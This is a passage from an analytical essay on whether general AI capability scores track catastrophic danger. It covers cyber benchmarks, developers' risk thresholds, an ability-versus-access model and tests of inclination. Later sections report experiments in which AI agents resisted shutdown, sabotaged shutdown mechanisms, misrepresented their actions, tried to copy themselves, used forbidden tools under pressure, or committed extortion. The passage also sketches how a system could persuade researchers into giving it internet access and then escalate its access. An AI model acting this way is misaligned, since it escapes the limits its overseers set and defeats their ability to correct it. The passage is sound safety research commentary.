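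If scores on two tests follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.73 means that in about one pair of language models out of four, the model with the lower score on the first test has the higher score on the second. With the correlations between hazardous knowledge and general scores, this happens in closer to one pair in six. A general score therefore ranks systems by hazardous knowledge much better than chance, but a tester who relied on it alone would regularly misjudge which of two systems has more of that knowledge.

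The errors are also likely to be more common among systems of about the same age, where they cause the most trouble. Suppose there are three generations of language models, with average scores of 30, 50 and 70 on both a general test and a cyber test. Each generation has four models, one for each combination of scoring 10 points above or below the generation's average on the two tests. Within a generation, the two scores are uncorrelated. But the correlation across all twelve models is 0.73, because average scores on both tests rise from one generation to the next.

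Epoch AI warns about this. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and language models released that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any benchmark. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, and their rankings might well differ from one benchmark to another. Ren and colleagues' figures raise a similar doubt, because hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry correlated slightly more with training compute than with the general score. More compute could have raised both hazardous knowledge and the general score without either contributing to the other.

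As long as developers keep improving everything at once, a general score will remain a fair guide to danger, even if compute drives the whole relationship between the two. The score becomes less reliable when a developer trains for something in particular. Burnell and colleagues found an early case in instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a language model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50), although larger models tended to be better at both. Similarly, a developer could train a system heavily to find flaws in software, which could make it much more dangerous while barely changing its average score.

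Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't show where a dangerous skill begins, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Kearns describes a test of modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) on which smaller language models seemed to have no ability. Accuracy began to rise suddenly once training exceeded about $10^{22}$ calculations. Other researchers have disputed such jumps, since the choice of scoring rule can make steady progress look abrupt. But if a dangerous skill did develop this way, a general score could rise for years with no change in danger, then pass the level at which the skill appears without any sign of it. This possibility is a problem for anyone who sets a threshold on a general score, including European regulators, whose rules refer to benchmarks when they classify general-purpose AI.

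### The cyber results of 2026

Over the past year it has become possible to compare changes in a general score with changes in a dangerous skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, provides the data on the skill. AISI gave language models tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained computer systems, and estimated how long each task would take a human expert. It then calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

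In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, or about 5.9 times a year. Two new language models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

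Epoch AI's general index shows no comparable break over the year as a whole. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to that trend.

The speeds of the two series shouldn't be compared directly, because a steady rise in a general score can go with rapid doubling in task length. Suppose a system must get every step of a task right. If it succeeds at 99 per cent of steps, it has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a task of 22 steps. At 99.5 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing 44 steps, so a half-point gain in accuracy doubles the task length. But this doesn't explain why one series would depart from its own past trend while the other stayed on its trend. Measured against those past trends,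 cyber skill seems to have moved ahead in a way that the general index didn't capture.

METR's results give some support to the same conclusion. AISI calculates that METR's time horizon for software work had been doubling every 4.2 months, and that including Claude Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to 4 months. That system far exceeded the cyber trend but made little difference to the trend for software in general. This is weak evidence, though, because one extra system can't move a fitted trend very far.

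There is reason for caution about the cyber figures too. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the system could process. When a system passes nearly every task, it is unclear how much harder the tasks would have to be for it to fail. A comparison of the index in August 2025 and September 2026 also can't rule out a jump in the spring followed by slower progress.

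AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a system has to attack from start to finish, don't depend on those estimates of length. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which no system had solved before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the attacker already had access at the start, so the results don't show what would happen against a well-run company. But the system carried out a long attack without help, which is much closer to real danger than answering questions about one.

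The earlier version of the same system hadn't completed both ranges. Its general score might therefore have been out of date as a guide to the system's cyber skills within weeks, even though the system's name was the same.

The 2026 results fit the rest of the evidence on premise 3. Both language models that broke the cyber trend were among the most advanced of their time, so a general score would very probably have placed them near the top of any list of systems to worry about. But it would have been much less useful for predicting the size of the jump in cyber skill. In a plain average of 41 benchmarks, a rise from 20 to 90 per cent on a single cyber test adds only 1.7 points, which a tester who looked only at the average could easily mistake for ordinary progress.

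## The claim that a few specific skills carry the danger

Premise 4 is that a system's potential to cause a catastrophe depends mainly on planning, prediction, persuasion and the other skills that make up broad competence. A familiar argument for it is that humans control what happens to chimpanzees, and owe that control to intelligence more than to physical strength. In this comparison, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, none of which is specific to weapons.

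Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, and that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. So a large lead in general ability doesn't always bring power, and something else has to explain why it sometimes does. People who hold the counter-claim look first to a few specific skills to explain this for AI systems.

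### What the lists of dangerous skills contain

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list nine capabilities that developers should test for. They are concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society. The nine are:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
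- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, which includes knowing that one is an AI model and whether one is undergoing a test
- self-proliferation, which includes breaking out of one's local environment, earning money and renting computing power

Few of these skills are narrow. Cyber-offence and weapons acquisition come closest, but Shevlane and colleagues' description of cyber-offence also includes making good decisions after getting into a network. Long-horizon planning has to work within and across many domains, adapt to unexpected obstacles and carry over to new settings without much trial and error. Ordinary projects require the same ability, so a good test of general capability would include it. Self-proliferation is more a series of tasks than a single skill, and some of those tasks are quite ordinary.

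Shevlane and colleagues also leave out many "generically useful" abilities, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, although they accept that these could contribute to harm. The omission makes sense for testing because nearly every current language model understands text. A reading test therefore wouldn't separate the dangerous models from the rest, even if they need that ability to cause harm.

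"Depends chiefly on" is therefore ambiguous. General skills may be necessary for nearly every route to catastrophe yet do little to distinguish one advanced system from another. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities. They also consider the most advanced models especially risky, partly because these models do well at more kinds of tasks and so have more opportunities to cause harm. Both views are consistent with premise 4.

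### Thresholds by domain

Developers have mostly built their safety rules around specific domains. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is based on the belief that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if it is measurable and could plausibly lead to severe harm that people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

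OpenAI sets two thresholds for each domain. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind also sets thresholds by domain, and it added a further set of levels in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

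GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level, and the rating is for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

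Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have been exposed to the material before, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

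This evidence mostly concerns the first condition, which describes a recognisable specialist skill. The second condition depends at least as much on planning. A system that was very good at finding flaws and writing attacks that exploit them, but couldn't plan a whole operation, could meet the first condition and fail the second.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons raise a similar question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Several weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the same finding for another Anthropic model, describes the group CB-2 is concerned with as a well-resourced team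 that lacks the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon.

The weaknesses that keep a model below the CB-2 threshold may be general ones rather than a single missing skill. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi relays Anthropic's explanation of why an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, needed less strict biological safeguards than Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 spent effort on unproductive checks of its own work, misjudged the scope of tasks and over-engineered them. These faults are not gaps in its knowledge of biology, and they would also be a problem in software work. If faults like these keep a model from being more dangerous, ordinary improvements in its judgement could make it more dangerous, as we would expect from premise 4.

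The same models also provide evidence for the counter-claim, because two models with almost the same general score differed in dangerous skills. On a capability index that Anthropic calculates, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Fable 5 scored 161. Claude Mythos 5 is the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, an arrangement that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors also describes. According to thezvi, Opus 5 could not chain attacks together as Mythos 5 could, partly because Anthropic had deliberately avoided training it on cyber tasks. On virology, Opus 5 looked marginally better.

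However, thezvi judged that on dangerous tasks Opus 5 was much closer to Mythos 5 than to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so a general capability score would have ranked its risk roughly correctly. He also doubted that avoiding cyber training would work for long. Opus 5.5 later matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1, the successor of Mythos 5, on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic reported for it.

### What a list can miss

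A list of dangerous skills protects only against dangers someone has thought of. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety rules of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, because their rules focus on categories fixed in advance, such as cyber-offence and weapons of mass destruction.

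If a new model's general score is far higher than expected, developers have a reason to look for dangers that no one has named yet. This only partly solves the problem, since the cyber results of 2026 suggest that a large jump in one skill can barely move an average.

The lists may also favour skills that testers know how to measure. OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as a single risk. In 2025 it split that category, continuing to track self-improvement but moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a lower research tier. That tier is for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that don't cause direct risks themselves. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly objected that autonomy was developing rapidly and that these risks belonged at the top level.

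The objection matters for premise 4 because the demoted skills are the broadest ones. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication includes surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, which closely resemble the items on Bostrom's list of convergent means. The absence of these skills from the tracked list reflects how well they can be measured at least as much as any finding that they are harmless. OpenAI later included harmful manipulation and loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework, a public document written to meet specific regulatory obligations.

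### A pathway of seven steps

A simple model helps to show when a specific skill matters more than broad competence. Suppose a catastrophe requires seven steps, all of which must succeed, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chances at another. If the chance of success at step $i$ is $p_i$, the chance of completing the whole pathway is

$$P=p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5\,p_6\,p_7$$

Raising one step from $p$ to $p'$ multiplies $P$ by $p'/p$. An improvement of a given size therefore does most good at the weakest step. The results depend on who already has which skills:

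| Who carries out the steps | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all seven |
|---|---|---|
| A system alone | 0.8 at all seven | 0.21 |
| The same system after perfecting one step | 1 at one, 0.8 at six | 0.26 |
| The same system after improving at everything | 0.9 at all seven | 0.48 |
| An expert who lacks one skill | 0.9 at six, 0.1 at one | 0.053 |
| The expert with a narrow tool for that step | 0.9 at all seven | 0.48 |
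| A novice who lacks three skills | 0.9 at four, 0.1 at three | 0.0007 |
| The novice with the same narrow tool | 0.9 at five, 0.1 at two | 0.006 |
| The novice with an assistant that covers all three | 0.9 at all seven | 0.48 |

No single skill matters very much for a system that acts alone and is equally good at everything. Perfecting one step multiplies its chance of success by only 1.25, so it has to improve broadly to become much more dangerous. But a tool that does one thing well multiplies the expert's chance of success by nine, whatever the tool's average score on other tasks.

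Specific skills therefore matter most when people supply the other abilities a task requires. A system acting alone has to supply them itself, so broad competence matters most there. Shevlane and colleagues note that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes provide a capability that a model lacks.

Misuse doesn't always support the counter-claim. The narrow tool also multiplies the novice's chance of success by nine, but the result is still well under 1 per cent. A novice needs help with several things, and an assistant that can provide it starts to look like a generally capable system. OpenAI's biological thresholds cover both kinds of user. The High threshold concerns help for novices who want to create known threats, while the Critical threshold can apply to a model that enables an expert to develop a novel one.

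A gap also matters for a system that acts alone. Suppose one system has a 0.8 chance of success at every step, and another has a 0.1 chance at one step and about 0.917 at the other six. Both average 0.8, but the first completes the pathway 21 per cent of the time and the second only 6 per cent. If each can try every step three times, the figures rise to 95 and 27 per cent. A plain average can't distinguish these systems, so even if premise 4 is largely true of loss of control, an equally weighted score may not be a safe measure of that risk.

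Real steps are unlikely to be independent. If half of all targets are easy and half are hard, a system might succeed at 95 per cent of steps against the easy ones and 65 per cent against the hard ones. It still succeeds at 80 per cent of steps on average, but it completes the pathway 37 per cent of the time instead of 21, because its successes are concentrated on the easy targets. This correlation makes a catastrophe more likely than the simple model implies, but it doesn't change the gap's effect on the expert.

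The steps may also change while the system is carrying them out. Carlsmith contrasts a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with a system that seeks power and would work against people's efforts to stop it. Those people would change their defences in response. A system that had mastered only seven steps in advance would then fail at an eighth, so the ability to plan and learn matters much more against human opponents than on a fixed pathway. This is probably the best reason to accept premise 4 for loss of control.

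### Whether specialised systems would be safer

If loss of control requires broad competence, developers might avoid much of the danger by building specialised systems. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which AI consists of many services, each with a bounded task. Some of these services would help develop new ones. Together they could do what people expect of a superintelligent agent, without anyone needing to build a single agent with broad, long-term goals of its own.

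In such a world, individual tools' general scores would not show how dangerous the tools are together. Suppose each of the seven steps has its own tool, with a 0.9 chance of success at that step and no ability at the others. Each tool averages 0.13 across the seven steps, but someone who used them in turn would have a 0.48 chance of completing the pathway, the same as a single system with 0.9 at every step. A person or another system would still have to plan which tools to combine and in what order.

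In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025), El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine defend specialisation on other grounds, including computer security and the robustness of machine learning. They point out that computers already build complicated abilities from simple operations, so a general capability is in principle composed of specialised ones. They also answer three arguments for generality.

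One objection to specialization is that very repetitive work can damage workers' health and bore them, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues see no such concern for algorithms. Another is that integration has economic benefits. A company that owns every stage of production may save on contracts and coordination, and a software product may become more valuable when it connects to others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that integration also concentrates risk. When foreign attackers penetrated Microsoft's cloud in 2023, they compromised American institutions and may have endangered all of Microsoft's customers. This is a good reason to avoid depending on one large system, but it has little to do with how capable the system is.

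Their third argument for generality comes from statistics. Suppose someone wants to estimate three or more unrelated quantities, each from its own noisy data. According to a result known as Stein's paradox, a method that uses all the data together has a lower expected total error than estimating each quantity separately, whatever the true values are. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this argument compelling, but they object that it ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Pooling data can expose private information, and it gives malicious people more opportunities to corrupt the results. The theorem also applies only to total error, and the estimate of a particular quantity can get worse, so a developer who wants a system with only one skill can't rely on the theorem.

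Language models have improved greatly through training on very broad data, which is a stronger reason to expect generality than any theorem. If the cheapest way to build a good specialist is to train a generalist and restrict it, the most dangerous specialists will often have high general scores too. A high general score could then be a useful warning even if the danger came from a specific skill.

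The definition of "specialised" also matters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. By this definition, a language model with trillions of parameters counts as specialised if its only service is to recommend videos. This kind of specialisation restricts the model's affordances rather than its skills. The model might still be capable of much more, and its safety would then depend on nobody getting past the interface.

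Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, focus more directly on loss of control. They suggest making an AI agent less dangerous by confining its knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take, letting it plan only a short time ahead, or having a second AI system check its actions. The seven-step model shows why such limits could work. A system that acts alone must succeed at every step, so if it has no chance of succeeding at one of them, it can't complete the pathway.

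Bengio and colleagues' main proposal separates knowledge from action in a different way. Their "Scientist AI" would have broad understanding but no goals. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting on the world. Such a system could do very well on tests of scientific knowledge while posing much less risk of escaping control than an ordinary agent with the same score. It could still help a person with a harmful goal, unless safeguards blocked the answers. A high general score would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of losing control of the system, though possibly a fair guide to the risk of misuse.

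A specialised agent can still be dangerous if its speciality is dangerous. Carlsmith's argument about existential risk concerns systems that outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks" that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they would gain from power over people. A system could meet all these conditions and still have mediocre average ability across tasks, as Dung's remark about strategically important domains also implied.

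Carlsmith's definition falls between premise 4 and the counter-claim. The tasks that bring power can be few, as the counter-claim holds, but planning and an understanding of power are useful for almost every task. A tester who followed his definition would need to measure both, and would learn little from averaging them with the system's results on everything else.

### A narrow system with a dangerous skill

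*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an older and much simpler case, a drug-discovery program at a small American company. The program normally helped chemists find medicines and steered them away from toxic molecules. For a conference on new technology and weapons, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them.

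The program could not plan, hold a conversation or do anything outside its own field. It would have scored below the simplest chatbot on any broad test, and it had no way to escape anyone's control. But it could give a person with bad intentions something that a chatbot of the time could not.

It is less clear how much danger the program added. A proposed molecule is only one step towards a weapon, and chemists already knew of sufficiently toxic substances. If a group already had a 0.9 chance of completing that step, even a perfect program would multiply its overall chance of success by only 1.11. The program would matter far more to a group that had everything except a suitable molecule, for instance because it needed one that the authorities weren't looking for. The case shows that a system with almost no general capability can have a dangerous skill, but it isn't evidence that such skills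 are usually what would-be attackers lack.

A general capability score would give a regulator no reason to examine a program like this one. The same problem arises with ESM3, a more recent AI model for designing proteins.

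## What access and inclination add to ability

The second half of the counter-claim is that the same AI system can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it has access to and what it tends to do. Access changes a system's catastrophic potential, while inclination affects only how likely the system is to cause harm. Evidence about inclination therefore can't refute premise 4, but it matters to anyone who uses a general score to estimate risk.

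### Three senses of "can"

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, work backwards from the effects of an AI system to their causes, so that auditors know what to check. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its abilities, its propensities and its affordances. Those depend in turn on how developers train, secure and release the system. The framework separates three things people may mean when they say that a system can do something:

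| Kind of capability | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Whatever the system could do with any affordances at all | A chatbot that is saved on a disk and not running is still able to chat in this sense |
| Contextual | What it could do right now, with the affordances it has | A system without an internet connection can't browse the web |
| Reachable | What it could do now, or after obtaining further affordances from where it is | A language model that can't add two six-digit numbers could do so by finding an online calculator |

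A benchmark measures contextual capability in a setting the tester has chosen. Changing the setting can change the result even when the underlying ability stays the same, as happened with GPT-5.5 when AISI lifted the text limit in its cyber tests.

Sharkey and colleagues count more than a system's tools among its affordances. They include the number of people who use the system, because each of them may act on its output, and the programs that connect it to other software, robots or AI models. Guardrails reduce affordances, for instance by requiring a person's permission before the system spends money or runs code. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to widen a system's access, even if nobody has retrained it. A general capability score would not prompt this audit, because wider access would not change the score.

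Ability and access aren't always clearly separate. A language model may lack a cyber skill but pick it up if someone puts a software manual in its instructions. Sharkey and colleagues treat the instructions as part of the system, so on their account the manual changes what the system can do. A test without the manual would therefore measure a different system from the one in use.

### Power as the thing to worry about

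In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a similar distinction to argue more broadly that the concern should be power, not intelligence. They propose "unpacking intelligence into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over advanced AI, and directing it to become a growing share of human work.

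If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, general capability scores could rise for years without a matching rise in danger, provided that people limit what AI systems are allowed to do. The essay warns that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarises the essay's policy advice as a preference for resilience, meaning a society that can withstand harm. She objects to the word "normal" because she thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

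The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a related conclusion after defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) adds that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

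Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence is almost the same as Patel's, but their measure, universal intelligence, avoids the problem. It places every agent in the same set of environments, so Stalin would be measured without his army and secret police. For the same reason, it can't show who is powerful. Benchmarks have this limitation too, since a fair comparison gives every system the same tools.

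### How capable systems come to have access

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people give capable systems access because they need it to be useful. A system that can run a company's servers is of little use without passwords, which a system that only drafts emails doesn't need. Access may therefore rise with ability among systems in use. If so, a general capability score could rank systems by danger fairly well even though it doesn't measure access.

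People tend to give more capable models more access, but they could choose otherwise. A developer can restrict its most capable model, as developers' safety thresholds sometimes require, while thousands of people connect a weaker and cheaper one to their bank accounts. A developer that publishes a model's parameters also gives up control over access. The relationship between ability and access could therefore weaken or even reverse if regulators paid attention only to the highest-scoring models.

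The other part of the reply is harder to answer because a capable system may be able to obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which researchers type to it. If it is capable enough, it might manipulate the researchers into connecting it to the internet. They also point out that expensive and capable systems are attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves out of a developer's control. For these reasons, they expect ability and access to become correlated at high levels of ability, although the two are separate in principle.

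A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are five kinds of access, and a system starts with only the first:

- a terminal
- the internet, which a system at the terminal can obtain by persuading a researcher, if its ability is at least 3
- a bank account, which it can open over the internet with an ability of 2
- rented computers, which it can pay for from the account with an ability of 2
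- a company's private network, which it can enter from the internet with an ability of 5

What each system can eventually reach depends on its ability and on whether its operators connect it to the internet at the start:

| Ability | Starting with the terminal only | Starting with the internet as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terminal | Terminal and internet |
| 2 | Terminal | Everything except the private network |
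| 3 or 4 | Everything except the private network | Everything except the private network |
| 5 | Everything | Everything |

At an ability of 2, withholding internet access also keeps the system from the bank account and the rented computers, but the restriction achieves nothing once ability reaches 3, because the system can then get the connection for itself. A tester who saw only this modest rise in ability would have little idea how much had changed.

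The example assumes that one number can measure persuasion, commercial sense and hacking skill, which premise 2 claims and its critics doubt. It also assumes that the system can talk to a researcher who is able to connect it. If nobody at the terminal has the authority or the equipment to do so, persuasion won't work. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is stronger where people can remove a route to power altogether than where they can only make it harder to follow.

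### A laboratory trial and an internet connection

Experiments on people and on AI systems give some idea of how much access matters in practice. Hong and colleagues' trial, published in February 2026, tested whether mid-2025 language models helped 153 novices with laboratory work. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

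The slightly lower completion rate with AI help could be due to chance. If the trial divided its participants into groups of 77 and 76, the percentages correspond to four people with AI help and five without. With numbers that small, AI help could have halved the completion rate or doubled it. A later analysis looked at success on individual tasks instead, and estimated that AI help multiplied it by 1.4. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest reduction or a large improvement.

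The result looks quite different from AISI's finding that AI helps non-experts write protocols for viral recovery, but that finding did not cover carrying them out. A language model that advises a novice relies on the novice to do the laboratory work, and good advice may not make up for a lack of practice. In the seven-step model, this novice gets help with one missing skill but still lacks the others.

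That reading supports the counter-claim, because it implies that a language model can know a lot while enabling comparatively little harm. But the trial can't confirm that reading, since the participants may have failed because the advice was poor. If so, better models would help them more. The models in the trial are now more than a year old and well behind the best available.

In August 2026 AISI reported on 122 test runs in which the AI models themselves had internet access. It counted 19 actions that nobody had authorised, which occurred in 10 of the runs. One model took 17 of the actions and another took the other two.

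About 92 per cent of the runs had no unsanctioned action, although every run had access to the open internet. That access made such actions possible, but it can't by itself explain why one model took so many more than another. The models may have differed in ability, inclination or both. Nineteen actions, nearly all by a single model, are too few to show how either relates to a general capability score.

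### What the early tests of inclination measured

Inclination is harder to measure than ability. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, a tester can prove that a system has an ability by getting the system to use it once, in any setting. Showing what the system tends to do requires a representative sample of settings, and there are far too many to try them all.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of AI systems seeking power against their developers' wishes. Hadshar considered the evidence worrying but inconclusive, and noted that such behaviour might appear only in systems with more general capability or more persistent goals.

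Several experiments have since produced behaviour that resembles what instrumental convergence predicts. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) cites work by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and in some cases tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this to the agents pursuing a goal with tools and awareness of their situation, rather than to any survival instinct. However, the settings were adversarial, which can make such behaviour much more likely.

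Researchers disagree about what these experiments measured. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) sorts them by whether they test what a language model can do or what it tends to do. It classifies Apollo Research's tests of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, as tests of ability, because the instructions pushed the models strongly towards a goal. It also classifies RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication, as a test of ability. A model that copies itself when told to has shown that it can do so and that it follows instructions.

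Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment" come closer to measuring inclination. They placed models in fictional companies, where some committed extortion or leaked information. But the scenarios included a threat to replace the model, so they show how models behave under unusual stress. The models may also have recognised that the scenarios were fictional and acted out the role the story seemed to suggest.

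In the shutdown experiments, models working through simple mathematics problems often sabotaged the mechanism for shutting them down. The main difficulty in interpreting this result is that the models may have been following their prompts. A follow-up analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the sabotage. A model told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown may be choosing between instructions rather than trying to survive.

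*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For instance, a model might recommend replacing an outdated system when it is the proposed replacement, but recommend keeping the same system when it is the one at risk. This kind of test can reveal a bias without relying on a dramatic story. However, a biased judgement does not necessarily lead to action, since a model may argue for its own survival and still let someone switch it off.

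### PropensityBench

The largest of these tests is Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues' *PropensityBench* (2025), which separates inclination from ability by supplying the ability. An AI agent receives simulated tools that stand in for dangerous skills, so it needs no knowledge of biology or hacking to use them. Each test proceeds as follows:

1. The agent receives a job, a task and two tools that could complete the task. Its instructions forbid one of the tools and explain the harm that using it would do.
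2. Whenever the agent tries the permitted tool, it gets an error message, which states that the fault is in the underlying software and not in anything the agent did.
3. The agent then receives up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure, for example from a deadline, a loss of revenue or a threat to replace it. The later messages come from more senior people.
4. The test ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool, or when it has held out through every message.

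The propensity score is the percentage of tests in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, and each is combined with six kinds of pressure.

The 12 language models scored an average of 18.6 per cent without pressure and 46.9 per cent with it. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score, 10.5 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 79.0 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 3.7 per cent without pressure to 77.8 per cent with it. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they answered "no" over 99 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these results.

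The scores under pressure also depend on how many chances the agent had to give in. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 stages, including the one before any pressure, would score 49 per cent. Most of the models showed a different pattern, since those that gave in did so after two or three messages on average. Even so, a score of 50 per cent doesn't mean that a model would break the rules half the time in ordinary use.

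Tool names also affected the results. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, the average score rose from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent, although the agents still received the same warnings. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. Part of the agents' apparent good behaviour may therefore be a reaction to alarming words.

### Whether inclination follows ability

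Sehwag and colleagues compared the propensity scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They report a correlation of about 0.10 and conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety. The caption of their graph describes a correlation with propensity, but the main text describes one with safety, the opposite, so the direction of the relationship is unclear. Either way, a correlation of 0.10 means a model's general rating explains about 1 per cent of the variation in its score.

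The evidence for decoupling is weaker than it sounds. With only 12 models, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. LMArena ratings are also a narrow measure of general capability, since they are based on which answers people prefer in conversation.

A model's developer seems to matter more than its rating. The four OpenAI models averaged about 26 per cent under pressure and the three Google models about 75 per cent. OpenAI's scores fell from 46.1 per cent for the older GPT-4o to 10.5 per cent for o3, but the most capable Google model scored the highest of the three. Differences in training could easily produce this pattern. They could also hide a relationship between ability and inclination that would appear if every developer trained its models the same way.

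Earlier research gives some reason to suspect a relationship between general capability and inclination. Hadshar describes initial experiments in which larger language models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more likely to flatter their users and to express a desire for power or for avoiding shutdown. In another study, designers gave agents a badly specified goal, and the more capable agents departed further from what the designers had intended. Some of these departures appeared suddenly as capability increased. If this pattern holds for today's systems, a higher general capability score could also be a warning about inclination, but PropensityBench's comparison is too small to confirm this or rule it out.

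### Shortcuts in ordinary work

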